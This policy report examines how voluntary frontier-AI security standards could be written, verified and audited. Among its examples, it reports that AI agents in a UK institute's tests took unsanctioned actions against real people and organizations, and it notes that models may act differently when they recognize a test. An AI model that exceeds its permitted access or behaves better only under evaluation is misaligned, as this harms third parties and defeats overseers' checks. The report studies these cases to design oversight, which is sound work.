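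SB 813 does not require developers to hire one of these organizations, and the benefit for those that do is modest. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, the fact that it had an audit under one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". American courts already tend to treat compliance with an industry standard roughly this way, as evidence of reasonable care but not proof. An audit could also help the plaintiff if the report listed a weakness that the developer then ignored.

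An earlier version offered much more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects summaries of each draft, shows that the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify models. Courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if its model was certified at the time of the injury, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise.

The difference matters to a developer deciding whether to pay for an audit. The developer in the earlier example had a 2 percent chance of losing a $2 billion lawsuit. A presumption that halved that chance would be worth $20 million, while audit evidence that lowered it only to 1.8 percent would be worth $4 million. Although these percentages are invented, they illustrate why the enacted law may attract fewer developers than the draft would have. But the legislature avoided giving strong legal protection based on standards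 that nobody had yet written.

The law may be useful sooner to other buyers of audits. Once the agency has designated some auditors, a government agency or an insurer could write contracts that require an audit by one of them. The designations will come too late for the auditors that the six accord companies promised to hire by the end of 2026.

### How the electricity grid's voluntary rules became law

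The US electricity industry went from voluntary standards to binding ones over nearly four decades. In November 1965 a blackout cut power to about 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Canada. Utilities responded in 1968 by founding the council now called NERC, which wrote rules for running the grid reliably. It could not fine anyone and relied on professional duty and pressure from other utilities for compliance.

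Adherence was incomplete, as the RAND study notes, and competition between power companies in the 1990s further strained the voluntary system. NERC began asking Congress for legal backing late in that decade. Congress had still not acted on 14 August 2003, when power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and shut down. An alarm system at the local utility, FirstEnergy, had failed, so its operators did not realize how serious the situation was. The blackout spread to about 50 million people. A joint US-Canadian task force found several violations of NERC's rules and recommended above all that Congress make the rules mandatory, with penalties.

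Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of August 2005, which divides the work as follows:

1. NERC drafts a standard with the help of industry experts.
2. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves it or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to address a subject, but it does not write the standard itself.
3. NERC and its regional partners check compliance and can impose penalties, initially up to $1 million a day for each violation.
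4. FERC can review those penalties or start its own enforcement.

FERC gave NERC this role in 2006, and the first 83 standards became binding in June 2007. Cybersecurity standards followed in 2008.

NERC already had experts, procedures and a body of rules from its voluntary years, so the government could enforce a large set of standards within two years of the law. A voluntary AI standard could similarly prepare the way for legislation, especially if its drafters write it so that a regulator could later enforce it.

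The case does not show that binding rules made the grid more reliable, because technology and investment changed too, and no comparable American grid kept voluntary standards. A legal penalty might not have prevented the blackout, since faulty software and confused operators also contributed to it. Power companies are also easier to regulate than AI developers. They cannot move their lines and plants abroad, and regulators already supervised much of their business. A government that waits for an AI accident to create political support for binding rules may wait decades or face an accident whose damage it cannot repair.

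### A law can still leave the standard weak

OpenAI has proposed an American law that would require CAISI to evaluate advanced models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines the proposal clause by clause and finds that CAISI could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without the evaluation. The law would therefore ensure evaluation before release only if CAISI could keep up with new models.

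Khan also criticizes the order in which the proposal would make its changes. It would replace state AI laws with federal rules, but many of those rules depend on tests and definitions that do not exist yet. If Congress cancelled the state laws first, developers might face no working rules for years. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until the federal tests are ready. Anthropic published a competing proposal in June 2026 that would let the government block or reverse a deployment when a model fails its tests.

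### The routes side by side

The table compares how the three routes have worked so far. It uses the European code as the example of a code tied to law, because SB 813 has no designated auditors yet.

| | Standards body | Direct agreement | Code tied to law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About three years at ISO; about one for Britain's ready-made text | Weeks or months | Nine months for the EU code, but over five years from the draft law to the first enforcement powers |
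| Coverage | Anyone who adopts the standard, in any country | Only developers that sign | The law covers every provider on the market; the code covers signatories |
| Expertise | Engineers from companies, universities and agencies | Developers' staff and government testers, sometimes with classified knowledge | Independent experts, with comments from industry and others |
| Openness | Public comment on drafts, but members' employers may be hidden | Varies from a published page to a secret framework | Published code; many company reports stay confidential |
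| Verification | None unless a buyer, certifier or law requires it | Government tests, if the developer gives access | Reports to the regulator, which can demand more or test the model |
| Sanction | Lost contracts or reputation | Usually none in the text | Fines for breaking the law, not for breaking the code alone |
| Ease of exit | Stop using the standard, unless a contract requires it | Stop taking part | Withdraw the signature, but the legal duties remain |

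A code tied to law does best on sanctions and exit. If the law already exists, the government can have a detailed code in under a year. If it doesn't, a direct agreement is the only route likely to produce anything soon.

Mitch and colleagues used their judgment to rate four ways to govern AI security in the United States. The last column adds the closest of the three routes for each, though the matches are only approximate.

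| RAND's model | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry | Closest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High | Code tied to law |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium | Direct agreement through a contract |
| Certification by an industry group | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low | Standards body |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low | Direct agreement without a contract |

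The high ratings for government enforcement are based on a much stronger system than the EU has today. Mitch and colleagues imagine a new institute in the US Commerce Department with in-person inspections, quarterly risk reports, government hackers who test each developer's defenses, and the power to suspend operations. They also expect its standards to be designed to stop foreign states, while the European code lets developers decide whether to expect such attackers.

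The study recommends choosing a model according to how dangerous officials think advanced AI is. Strict rules may be worth the burden if officials believe it could cause a catastrophe, but an industry scheme may be enough if they think the risks are smaller. A government that cannot pass a law has only the other three models, of which authorization for federal use rates highest on security and compliance.

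## Writing requirements that can be checked

Whichever route a government takes, somebody has to be able to judge whether a company is following the resulting text. The September accord shows how hard this can be. The companies promised to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal. An auditor checking that promise would not know which models it covers, whose intentions matter or how many lapses are too many.

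### Three ways to write the same rule

Mitch and colleagues describe three basic types of security requirement. A prescriptive requirement specifies which measures a company must take. An outcome-based requirement sets a result and leaves the method to the company. A risk-informed requirement requires more protection where the danger is greater. The table shows the accord's promise written in each form.

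| | Prescriptive | Outcome-based | Risk-informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "During cyber tests, block every outgoing connection except to addresses on an approved list." | "In an agreed test, the model accesses systems without permission in fewer than 1 percent of runs." | "Assess what harm the model could do on outside systems, and isolate and monitor it accordingly." |
| Cost | Some engineering, but cheap to check | Hundreds of test runs for each model | Skilled staff at the company and at whoever reviews its assessment |
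| Easiest way to evade it | Approve far too many addresses | Choose easy tasks, or train the model on the test | Underestimate the danger |
| How it ages | Quickly, as technology changes | The target lasts, but the tasks become outdated | Well, if the company keeps repeating the assessment |

The people Mitch and colleagues interviewed disagreed about which type works best. One security manager found the detailed rules for classified information easy to follow because they left little room for doubt. Others thought such rules too rigid. A rule requiring a fence around every site with dangerous chemicals, for example, makes little sense for a laboratory on an open university campus, where controlling entry to the building would be more effective. One expert also warned that firms complete the checklist and assume they are secure.

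However, flexible rules are harder to follow and check. Small health-care providers struggled to complete the risk assessments that the US health-privacy law requires, and auditors can disagree about whether a security plan is good enough. Someone also has to review each plan, which takes a lot of work with thousands of firms but is less of a problem with only a handful of leading AI developers.

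Most regimes in the study mix the types. An AI standard could use risk to decide which models it covers, prescribe a few basic measures such as keeping logs, and set an outcome for how the model behaves. It could also borrow the payment-card standard's rule that a firm may replace a prescribed measure if it shows that the alternative achieves the same objective.

### Five levels of protection for model weights

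Another RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights* by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer's defenses would probably stop. A risk-informed requirement could use these levels as its scale.

| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
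| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

For example, a standard could require level 3 for any model that passes a threshold of cyber ability, and level 4 for any model that could do most of AI researchers' work. The European code's minimum list of attackers corresponds roughly to level 3.

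Compliance with the higher levels is hard to verify. An auditor could hire ten experts for a few months to test a claim of level 3, but nobody could stage a realistic level 5 attack as part of an audit. The RAND study therefore also lists measures a developer should take at each level. According to the study, level 5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national-security agencies.

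Developers have mostly published their security goals. In February 2025 Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended protection ranging from about level 2, for models that could help substantially with cyberattacks, to about level 4, for models that could fully automate AI research. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. This target is close to level 3, though weaker on insiders. Both companies have since revised their frameworks, and neither document was an independent finding that the company had reached a particular level. A government should ask each developer which level it meets now and who outside the company has checked.

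### A draft clause on unauthorized access

The accord's promise about hacking concerns what a model does, so it needs a different kind of test. A first draft of a checkable clause might read:

1. Scope: This clause covers any model whose cyber abilities pass the agreed threshold, from the first time it can act on a computer network, including during training, testing and use inside the company.
2. Authorized access: A model may read public web pages. It may log in to a system, change it or run code on it only if someone entitled to give permission has done so in writing beforehand, naming the system and the purpose.
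3. Test: Before release, testers give the model an agreed mix of tasks in a simulated network that includes systems it has no permission to use.
4. Pass threshold: The model passes if it makes no unauthorized access in 299 independent runs.
5. Evidence: The developer keeps the permissions, the model version, the test settings and a full record of the model's actions for three years.
6. Reporting: The developer reports unauthorized access to anyone else's system within 72 hours of discovering it, and explains the cause within 30 days.
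7. Exceptions: A senior manager outside the team concerned may waive part of this clause in writing for up to 30 days, for a stated purpose and with extra safeguards, and must tell the government.

A negotiator for the government and one for a developer could argue about every line of this.

### Which models, and whose permission?

The developer would prefer the standard to cover only models it has released, but the government would point out that the break-ins of summer 2026 happened during tests.

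The developer has a stronger argument when somebody else is running its models. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents it was testing had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. A developer could fairly refuse blame for a test that a government body set up.

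*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with customers. Developers know a model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while the businesses that adapt the model know how it will be used but may not know its weaknesses. A reasonable compromise is to make the developer responsible for the test result and for warning others about known problems, and whoever runs the model responsible for permissions and containment.

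The definition of authorized access would probably take longest to negotiate. The accord refers to "unintended" access, but the White House statement of 3 December refers to access in "unexpected ways", as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The two words can lead to different results when a developer knows that its model often tries to break out of tests, because the next attempt is unintended but not unexpected.

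Both words also require an auditor to work out what someone intended. AISI's instructions listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and put several systems off limits. OpenAI says AISI meant to authorize attacks only inside the simulation, but the agents were not explicitly told how they could use the internet. If permissions are written down, an auditor can compare what the model did with what it was allowed to do.

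The developer would object that an assistant is useless if someone has to approve every website it visits. The draft therefore lets a model read public pages freely but requires permission to log in or make changes. To save time, one permission could cover a category of systems, such as all of one customer's test servers. The government might also want to require permission for contacting strangers, since some of the agents in the British test targeted people, and "technical systems" may not cover them.

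A model that has permission to enter a customer's database might still copy far more records than its task requires. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* lists "excessive access" among the harmful actions OpenAI tests for, alongside unauthorized transactions, data loss and getting around controls. The draft tries to cover this by requiring a stated purpose for each permission.

### What the test should measure

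How safe a model looks can depend on the test. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model stays within its authorized scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from inside the company, Astra also received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehavior (OpenAI's safety documentation). But AISI announced in September 2026 that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than previous OpenAI models in its simulations. These findings can both be true because the tests measured different things. If a clause required only "testing for unauthorized access", the developer could choose the test that makes its model look safer.

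The negotiators therefore have to agree on several conditions:

- Safeguards. The government would want to switch off filters to see how the model itself behaves. The developer would rather test the product that customers get. They could do both and set a separate threshold for each.
- Difficulty. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, and in some of its runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. A developer could lower its failure rate by asking for easier tasks, so the clause should fix the share of very hard ones.
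- Length. A model that has to stop after ten minutes has less time to misbehave than one that works for a day. The clause should set a minimum running time or amount of computing power.
- Realism. A model may behave better if it recognizes a test, or take more liberties if it thinks nothing is real. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation in its own results, and AISI could not be certain when its agents understood that their actions were real.

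### How many runs are enough?

A model that behaves well in 20 runs could still misbehave in the next one. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent runs without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the negotiators want 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. They need enough runs that a model with a rate of exactly 1 percent would have at most a 5 percent chance of completing them all with no failures. The minimum is 299 runs, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.0495. A limit of 0.1 percent would need 2,995 runs.

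The developer might object that a zero-failure test is unfair to good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the limit, would still fail about a quarter of the time. A longer test that allows a few failures reduces this problem.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | If it is 0.5% | If it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
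| 1 | 473 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 5% | 39% | 97% |

All three tests protect the government equally well against a model at the 1 percent limit. The developer can pay for more runs to make an unlucky result less likely, so the clause could let it choose which test to use, as long as it chooses before testing starts. Otherwise a developer whose model failed once in 299 runs could switch to a longer test.

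Newer testing methods save time by stopping early. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind a tool introduced in AISI's *Optimal stopping*, describes a method that stops repeating a test question once the result is precise enough. In one typical evaluation, it removed between 57 and 97 percent of the planned trials. The method is useful for comparing models' average scores, but it doesn't shorten testing when a clause requires proof that failures are rare, because a zero-failure test can end early only when the model fails.

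The government might reply that 1 percent is still too high. At that rate, an agent that performed 10,000 tasks a day could break into something 100 times a day. The developer would answer that ordinary tasks give the agent far less incentive to break in than the test does. The test alone can't settle this disagreement, which is a good reason to collect reports from actual use as well.

In the British test, AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 4.5 to 14 percent. Even the lower end is far above the draft clause's limit. But the result does not measure how often products on the market fail, because the test runs had internet access, the classifiers were off and some of the tasks were faulty.

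The average also doesn't show the large differences between the seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs in which AISI used it (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3 percent). The other five models took none, but they had only 44 runs between them. Even if all five had the same failure rate, 44 runs without a failure would rule out only rates above about 6.6 percent.

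These calculations also assume that the runs were independent, which was not entirely true. Some agents found and reused what an earlier agent had left behind online, so one failure made others more likely. The intervals are therefore too narrow. For the same reason, testers using the draft clause should reset the whole environment before each run.

### Records, deadlines and exceptions

Auditors need to see every run, including those the developer abandoned or considered faulty. Otherwise a developer could repeat the test until the model passed and keep only the last set of results. Auditors also need a record of what the model did, not just the model's own account. Reed and colleagues note that a model's explanation of its reasoning can be plausible without being true.

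A developer would worry about handing over complete logs, which may contain trade secrets or customers' data. It could keep the logs itself and give the auditor a digital fingerprint of each file on the day the run ends. If anyone changed a log later, it would no longer match its fingerprint.

The draft gives the developer 72 hours to report, the same deadline the Pentagon sets for its contractors. The developer might want longer, because it can take weeks to work out why a model did something, so the draft separates a quick notice from a full explanation. The government should be more concerned about when the 72 hours begin. The unsanctioned activity in the British test took place between 25 and 28 July, and general security monitoring caught it only on the last day. If the deadline runs from discovery, a company that seldom checks its logs will have little to report. The clause could also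 require the developer to review logs within, say, seven days.

The negotiators would also argue about whether the developer must report attempts that a safeguard blocked. The government would want to know about them because they show what the model tries to do, but the developer might have thousands to report. A monthly count, with details of only the most serious attempts, should satisfy both.

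Some exceptions are necessary, since testers sometimes have to switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access in its cyber tests instead of allowing it by default. The research team has the most to gain from approving its own exceptions, though the developer may want to let it do so because waiting for someone else slows down work. The clause should also require approval in advance, or a company could excuse a break-in by approving it afterward.

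### Keeping the standard up to date

The US program for high-risk chemical plants, CFATS, shows what can happen when nobody maintains a sensible standard. The program covered sites that held more than certain amounts of dangerous chemicals. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of such plants. The program set 18 outcome-based standards, including ones for preventing theft, controlling access and securing computer systems. Each plant assessed its weaknesses and wrote a security plan, which the government then reviewed.

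The guidance on how to meet the standards dated from May 2009, and its cybersecurity part was still unrevised when government auditors reported on it in May 2020. By then its advice on securing computer systems was out of date, though the goal was still sensible. Even an outcome-based standard therefore needs its guidance revised regularly, because plants and inspectors rely on that guidance.

The program's legal authority then lapsed in 2023. An agreement with AI developers could lapse the same way if it has a fixed end date and the parties are busy or cannot agree on a new text. It is safer to keep the old version in force until a new one replaces it. Companies may be reluctant to sign an agreement with no end date, so it could let them leave after six months' notice.

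An AI standard also has parts that need to change at different speeds.

| Part | Who can change it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, scope and pass threshold | The government and the companies together | Yearly review, with published reasons for any change |
| Definitions and required measures | A technical committee that includes independent experts | After a short public comment period |
| Test tasks | The testers | At any time, without telling developers which tasks are new |

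Developers should have a say because they know which measures work, but they should not be able to revise the text alone. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found the cybersecurity rules of the electricity industry's own body did not fully cover the practices recommended by a leading standards organization.

A yearly review may be too slow for AI, so certain events should trigger an earlier one. These could include a serious incident, a leak of the test tasks, a new model that is much better at hacking than earlier ones, or a test that every model passes easily. Gains in capability are the easiest trigger to miss, because nothing has gone wrong yet. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it admits it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

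The minimum standard can fall even with regular reviews, because companies may ask for a lower threshold when one of them fails the test. The government can insist that no one may weaken a requirement without its written consent and a public explanation. That condition could also keep a useless requirement in place, so the committee should be able to replace a measure with another that protects at least as well.

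A standard can also become weaker without any change to its text, as the European code does with each strong open-weight release. A fixed threshold avoids this. Repeated exceptions can have a similar effect, because a waiver that a manager renews every month effectively replaces the rule. After the second renewal, the technical committee should either change the requirement or refuse the exception.

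## Verifying compliance without a right to inspect

Unlike a regulator with legal powers, a government that has only an agreement cannot demand records or enter a building. It sees only what the developer lets it see, so it has to negotiate access before signing. It has six main methods of verifying compliance, and most agreements will need more than one.

| Method | Access it needs | What it can miss | Who usually pays |
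|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | None, since an executive just signs a statement | Anything the company hides or does not know | The developer |
| Document review | Policies, logs and test records | Differences between the paperwork and daily practice | Whoever reviews the documents |
| External audit | Records, computer systems and staff, as far as the contract allows | Anything outside the agreed scope | The developer |
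| Government testing | The model, sometimes with its safeguards off | How the company guards the weights and uses the model internally | Taxpayers |
| Evaluators inside the company | Continuing access to staff, systems and decisions | Projects the company keeps from them | The developer or an outside fund |
| Inspection by consent | Entry to sites and systems at short notice | What happens between visits | The government |

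The table lists the methods roughly from weakest to strongest, but they also check different things. Suppose a developer promises that only 40 named employees can copy a model's weights. Government testers could question the model, even at length, without learning whether the developer kept that promise, but an auditor who checks the computer accounts might quickly find that someone else has access.

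### Statements, documents and scans

An attestation is cheap and makes a named executive responsible for the claim. In the United States, a knowingly false statement to the federal government can be a crime. But the executive may sincerely believe that 40 people have access when 41 do, because nobody has told her about the other one. Audits of health-care organizations and defense contractors found many failings that the firms' own assessments had not revealed.

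A document reviewer would ask for the list of 40 names and the policy behind it. Logs of who opened the files are better evidence, because a policy shows only what the company intended. Reports can help a government decide where to look more closely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plants to report performance figures and security events, and Mitch and colleagues note that it directs inspections towards plants with repeated or serious problems. An AI agreement could use incident reports in the same way, though a company that reports nothing would then attract the least attention. A few random checks would reduce that advantage.

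Software can check some requirements automatically, as the payment-card industry does with outside scans of merchants' networks. Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested these scanners in a study cited by Mitch and colleagues. They built an online shop with 35 security flaws they could switch on and off, then had six scanning services examine it. None fully followed the industry's scanning guidelines, and the shop could obtain certificates while it still had major flaws. The researchers also scanned 1,203 real shopping sites and found at least one violation of the card standard on 86 percent of them.

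The industry had approved these scanners, so an official list of approved checkers is not enough. Somebody also has to test the checkers, and a good way is to have them examine a system with known flaws.

### When the company pays its auditor

An external auditor can examine computer systems and interview staff, so an audit is much harder to satisfy with paperwork. However, the developer normally chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a different one next year, so an auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient.

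Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year. The rules for auditors looked strict. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

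Plants shopped around for lenient auditors. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

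1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

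Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29 percent of audits, often placing it just below the limit. The new system made such false reports 80 percent less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement seems to have come from better incentives rather than better auditors.

The plants also responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

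The changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most, although other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. But Gujarat already had certification and rotation before the experiment, which is a good reason not to rely on those two safeguards alone.

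### What an AI standard could copy

The central pool is the easiest part to copy. Each developer could pay into a fund, and a neutral body could use it to pay auditors a fixed fee. This needs no new law if the companies agree. The body should also publish how many hours each audit took, since an unusually short audit may not have been done properly.

Random assignment is harder because few firms are qualified. If only four firms can audit an advanced AI developer and two of them already advise it, the draw is between the other two. The neutral body could still choose the auditor without a draw, while letting the developer object to a firm with a specific conflict of interest, such as work for a competitor. This would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor.

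Repeat checks need some adaptation. A factory usually runs much the same way two weeks later, but a developer may have changed its model by then, so it would have to preserve the exact version and test settings. With only six companies in the September accord, there would also be too few audits to repeat one in five. A second team could recheck one in five findings within each audit instead. If each finding has a 20 percent chance of a recheck, and the auditor has falsified k of them, the chance that the second team examines at least one false finding is

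1 − 0.8ᵏ

An auditor that cheats only once would probably escape detection, but the chance of catching it rises to 67 percent if it reports five false findings and 89 percent if it reports ten.

Paying auditors for accuracy works only on questions that have a right answer. A second team can count how many people have access to the weights and compare its figure with the auditor's, but it has no similar way to score a judgment about whether managers take security seriously. If auditors earned more for agreeing with the second team on such questions, they might try to guess its opinion.

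A government relying on a voluntary AI standard lacks the powers of Gujarat's regulator, which could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off. The regulator punished the worst polluters most severely, which may be why they cut their emissions most. Under the September accord, reports about an AI developer go only to its board, so even honest reports might change nothing. A government should therefore ask for at least a summary of each report, including any serious problem the developer has not fixed.

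### The accord's undefined auditor

The September accord does not specify a testing method or set a common qualification for its "independent external auditor or evaluator," so almost anyone could fill that role.

Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, calls this a critical gap. In her Fortune opinion article, *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), she argues that the accord also fails to define independence or say how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, published methods, and independent review of auditors' work.

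Desai has a commercial interest in this. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so stricter qualifications would probably bring it customers and exclude some of its competitors. That is a good reason for a government to be careful about which qualifications it adopts, but the gap exists regardless of Desai's interest.

One of her examples is a firm that helps design a company's controls and later audits them. Mitch and colleagues found that auditors in existing security regimes often advise firms on how to meet the requirements, which is useful, especially for small firms. A government inspector can give this advice without earning anything from it. But a commercial auditor that sells advice would later be judging its own work, so the standard should stop a firm from doing both jobs for the same developer.

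In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard contract terms, and that people moving between AI companies and audit firms observe a waiting period. Without standard terms, developers can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. The study calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

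### Is it too early to accredit auditors?

A reasonable reply to Desai is that accreditation now would lock in immature methods. An accrediting body has to define a competent audit, and today it would probably describe what established firms already sell. A small research group that is very good at finding dangerous abilities might fail to qualify because it lacks an accounting firm's procedures. Firms that had paid for accreditation would then have a reason to resist better methods.

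Brundage and colleagues share some of this concern. They warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise or fall behind the technology, but they still recommend accreditation, with different tiers and specialties. Desai herself says that neither technical evaluators nor traditional auditors are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

A government could regulate auditors' independence without prescribing their methods. Rules on financial ties and on auditing one's own work are well established in accounting, and the government has little reason to wait to adopt them. It could assess technical skill by results, for instance by building a simulated company network with 30 known weaknesses and counting how many each applicant finds. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from economic theory, in which an employer randomly changes something and sees whether the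 monitor reports it. Accreditation could expire after two years, so that a firm with outdated methods would have to pass a newer test.

California has begun taking this approach with SB 813's designations and AB 1405's registry of AI auditors. A registry helps buyers find auditors and can make it easier to trace a bad report to its author, but being listed doesn't prove that an auditor is competent.

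Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that at the December meeting the companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, and stressed the importance of standards for auditing their internal controls. The forum's members know a lot about how their systems work, but companies should not have the final say on how strictly auditors examine them.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit that oversees auditors of US public companies. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Congress gave the accounting board its powers by law in 2002. A voluntary version would have only the powers that developers and auditors granted it in contracts, but those could be enough for it to remove a careless auditor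 from an approved list.

### How much confidence an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how thorough an audit was. Otherwise, "the auditor found no problems" can mean that the auditor searched the whole company or that it read a few documents.

| Level | What it means | Could auditors do it in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses particular systems | Yes, this was the best current practice |
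| 2 | The auditor sees more confidential information, depends less on the company's word and looks at risks across the company | Proposed as a near-term goal |
| 3 | The auditor takes still less for granted and examines more of the company's systems and processes | No |
| 4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | No |

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends level 1 audits for advanced AI in general and level 2 audits soon for the companies closest to the state of the art. These levels describe how much confidence an audit gives in a company's claims, while RAND's five security levels describe the attackers a company can stop. For example, a developer might claim that its defenses can stop criminal groups, but a level 1 audit would give only limited confidence in that claim.

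A level 2 audit could involve training records, information about how the company uses its computers, and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could view the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI tools could summarize material too sensitive to share directly. An auditor using such a tool would need to make sure the company had not influenced the summary.

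The scale has had little practical testing so far, and some contributors to the study work for organizations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could benefit from more auditing. A government could still use it now to make audit reports clearer, by asking every auditor to state the level, what the company refused to show, and which model versions the audit covered.

The report should also state when its conclusions expire. Brundage and colleagues point out that such conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as who reports to the board, but a major new model or a serious incident should prompt an immediate check. Automated monitoring can cover settings that change from day to day.

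### Government testers

Developers do not pay government testers, some of whom can use classified knowledge of how foreign spies work. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that CAISI's testing agreements build on Biden administration agreements that officials renegotiated.

Testing a model is only part of verifying a security standard. Testers may show that a model refuses to attack a hospital's computers, but they do not see whether the company keeps the model's weights on a badly protected server. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) draws a similar distinction between voluntary review, which lets a government and a company exchange information, and accountability, which usually also requires standards, transparency and some way to judge whether the company has kept its promises. BBB National Programs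 is a nonprofit that runs self-regulation programs for other industries, so it has an interest in that argument.

Khan notes that with roughly five leading developers, a government team could do the assessments faster and more independently than a new market of private assessors. The case for private auditors is stronger if a government cannot hire enough experts, or if it has reasons not to look hard for problems. It may want a model for its military, for example, or want its national companies to stay ahead. If the government and an outside auditor each checked some of the other's findings, it would be harder for either to overlook a problem.

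### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a developer can see problems that an annual report leaves out, such as engineers sharing passwords to meet a deadline, or a manager repeatedly renewing an exception that was meant to last a week. She can also check a model during training and internal use, before any customer has it.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. How much such evaluators add will depend on the terms. A government should ask for at least the following:

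- An outside organization employs the evaluators and decides their pay and promotion.
- They can enter meetings and systems that matter for the standard without asking for permission each time.
- They can report a serious problem to the government without the company's approval.
- The company cannot remove an evaluator without giving the government a reason in writing.
- Each evaluator leaves after a fixed period and cannot take a job at the company for some time afterwards.

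The last condition matters because people who share an office tend to become friends. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at one nuclear plant for a similar reason. Those inspectors have legal authority, but an AI company could end a voluntary arrangement after an unwelcome report.

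The company could fairly object that an embedded evaluator may learn secrets worth billions of dollars, and that one who also visits a competitor could reveal them by accident. A separate team for each developer would reduce that risk, but it would cost more and make companies harder to compare. A small shared team could receive only the findings and check whether some evaluators are stricter than others.

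### Inspection by consent

A developer can agree in advance to let government inspectors visit, even if no law requires it. US contractors that hold classified information already accept security reviews as a condition of their work. An AI agreement could allow, say, two routine visits a year and one at 24 hours' notice.

Short notice matters because a company can prepare for a visit it expects. In Gujarat, plants knew when their auditors would come and could run their pollution controls that day. A developer that expects inspectors next month could cancel old accounts, update its software and move a risky experiment elsewhere. Doing so overnight would be much harder, especially if inspectors could compare what they saw with stored logs.

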